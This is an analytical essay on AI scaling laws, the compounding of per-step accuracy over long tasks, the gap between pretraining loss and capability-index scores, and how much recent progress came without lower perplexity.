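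A developer that wants to cut its reducible loss by 10% every year needs twice the effective compute each year if α = 0.154, or about 31 times as much after five years. If α = 0.05, it needs 8 times as much each year and about 38,000 times as much after five. If the number of chips stays fixed, AI researchers have to supply the whole increase through better methods. They would have to find another twofold or eightfold saving in compute every year, while new ideas get harder to find.

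Whether the loop sustains itself then depends on how much better the AI gets at research when its loss falls by 10%. If it improves enough to find the next saving in no more time than the last one took, the loop continues even at a small α. The scaling law doesn't predict this improvement, so a small exponent makes a runaway loop less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and asks for better data. He wrote in September 2026, two months before OpenAI published losses that had fallen much faster that year. A backlog of chips and research could have caused that faster fall without any stronger feedback, so the losses don't refute him.

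### Small gains compound

Long tasks can turn a small gain in accuracy into a large one in usefulness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a task with n steps, each of which the model has to get right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. The length it can finish half the time follows from setting this to one half:

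n = ln(1/2)/ln p ≈ 0.69/(1 − p).

If errors at each step are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, that length doubles to 138 steps, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point, which looks like a plateau. At 99.9%, the length is 693 steps. If the user wants a 90% chance of success, the lengths at 99% and 99.5% shrink to about 10 and 21 steps, but the second is still about twice the first.

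Halving the error rate, 1 − p, always doubles the length of task, but this only partly answers Ord, because the error rate itself falls slowly with compute. Assume, for illustration, that the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss. The length of task then grows as C^α. At α = 0.154, doubling compute lengthens it by 11%, and doubling the length takes 90 times the compute. At α = 0.05 it takes a million times, which is Ord's figure. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, as in the forecast to 2030, the length would grow by about 45% a year at α = 0.154. Compounding therefore keeps the proportional gain in task length constant as accuracy approaches 100%, but the length still grows only as a power of compute, with the same small exponent. The case for scaling depends on doubled task length being worth far more than a halved error rate sounds, which is plausible for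 work that now needs a person to step in every hour.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks when planning and knowledge are not obstacles. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even small models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, a benefit that a one-turn test would not have shown.

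The experiments also contradicted the assumption that errors are independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and long inputs explained only part of the decline. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models were affected too, but models that reasoned before answering largely were not. With such reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

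If each mistake makes later ones more likely, the model can complete only shorter tasks, and lowering its error rate helps less. If the error rate starts at 1%, reaches 2% by the fiftieth step and keeps rising at that pace, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 47 steps, compared with 69 steps at a constant 1%. Halving the error rate at every step raises the 47 steps to 78, an increase of two thirds instead of a doubling. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better than the formula implies, because a wrong step would no longer spoil the whole task.

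### Abilities along OpenAI's loss scale

Pachocki has compared the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's code with what the models could do. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a table of his comparisons, which lists fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT, beside GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics" and that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

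On a power law with a floor of 0.5 nats and α = 0.154, getting from a loss of 0.76 to that window takes 5 to 11 times the effective compute. With a floor of 0.6 nats, and α raised to 0.25 to keep the slope at 0.76 the same, it takes 7 to 16 times. Both ranges are roughly a year of growth at the forecast's pace.

It is harder to predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. The observation about mathematics was made after the fact, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Raschka is struck by how well loss still tracks perceived performance, even though it measures token prediction rather than success at tasks. But two quantities that both improve over the years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to compare models that have similar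 losses but differ in other ways, and OpenAI's own series includes some.

### Similar losses, different scores

The scores in the next table come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. oaoage lists them alongside the losses on OpenAI's code.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
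| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost equal losses.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has the model try tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results. As Kaplan points out, the pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. The loss also doesn't reflect reasoning at the time of use, because writing out intermediate steps before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning) leaves the measured perplexity unchanged.

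Loss still seems to matter when the later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 has o3's kind of reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. If that rate held, GPT-4o would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through pretraining alone. This is only a rough estimate, because it comes from two models that differed in more than their loss.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time.

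### What a point on the index means

The index rests on item response theory, which psychologists use to put people who took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a·(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and at two units above, 88%. A program estimates every θ, b and a together from the table of results. ECI does much the same with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

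Epoch AI makes the two indexes comparable by stretching and shifting the mathematics scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a score of 149 doesn't mean 17% more ability than 127.

Unlike degrees of temperature, equal steps on the index need not be equal amounts of anything, because they depend on the choice of σ. Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and we relabel each ability θ as e^θ. The models are now at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one. If we change the curve to match, by taking the logarithm of the new ability before applying σ, the formula predicts the same benchmark results as before, so we can't use the results to determine which scale is right. The results do determine the order of the models, so o3 still ranks above GPT-4.5 despite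 its higher loss, but we can't tell from its 22-point lead how much more capable it is.

Part of the apparent gap between loss and ability may also arise because the index favors the skills that later training improves most. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including ECI, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure is based on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

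### Progress at fixed perplexity

To estimate how much models improve without a lower loss, Ivanov used his 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokenizer. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

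The coefficient on the date, which is the yearly gain at fixed perplexity, was 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed perplexity was 52% of that rise (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text or miscellaneous data instead of code.

If this carried over to a world where developers agreed to cap perplexity, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. After two years, the best score would have risen by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov cautions that it may not carry over. Developers would move resources from pretraining to other methods, which could speed those methods up or exhaust their easy gains sooner, and closed models may behave differently from open ones. oaoage reports a worry at Anthropic that a cap would push development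 toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The estimate has weaknesses even as a description of the past. Nineteen models over 18 months is a small sample, and Ivanov found that restricting it to a single laboratory could shift the result noticeably, though the 52% stayed within the error bars. The release date also reflects everything else that changed over time, including longer reasoning and training data chosen to resemble the benchmarks, so the 6.9 points do not measure reinforcement learning alone. The 52% is a ratio of distances on the index, so a different choice of σ could change it. The estimate is still the most direct evidence available that a large share of recent progress, perhaps half, did not come from lower pretraining loss.

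### What the pretraining exponent leaves out

The compute exponent α describes only the returns to pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning and inference compute, the operations a model uses while answering, have their own returns. The best-known charts of these returns, released by OpenAI with o1 in 2024, plot the model's accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics contest against training compute and against inference compute. In both charts, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Ord reads this as another case of steady gains requiring steeply rising amounts of compute. The charts cover one model on one test, and accuracy can't pass 100%, so they don't provide an exponent comparable to α.

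Inference compute can substitute for a better model when a computer can check the answers. A model that finds a proof in 1% of its attempts has an even chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs only 35, so doubling the success rate roughly halves the inference compute required. Without a reliable checker, the user would have to pick the one good proof out of 69, and most of the advantage of repeated attempts would disappear.

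Mathematics suits this approach well. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results in October 2026, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. An internal frontier model produced them, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro per result. Pachocki's threshold at 0.76 is hard to interpret on its own because the loss describes the base model, while results like these also depend on how the model was trained afterward and how long it may think.

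It is unclear how far the later stages can go without better base models. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. On that view, the base model would eventually limit the gains from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite a cap on perplexity.

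A developer could test both views by giving several base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and the same thinking time. If the gap between their scores widened, a lower pretraining loss would be worth more than base-model scores suggest, and each doubling of pretraining compute would increase the gains from the stages that follow. If the gap closed, α would matter less for capability than for loss.
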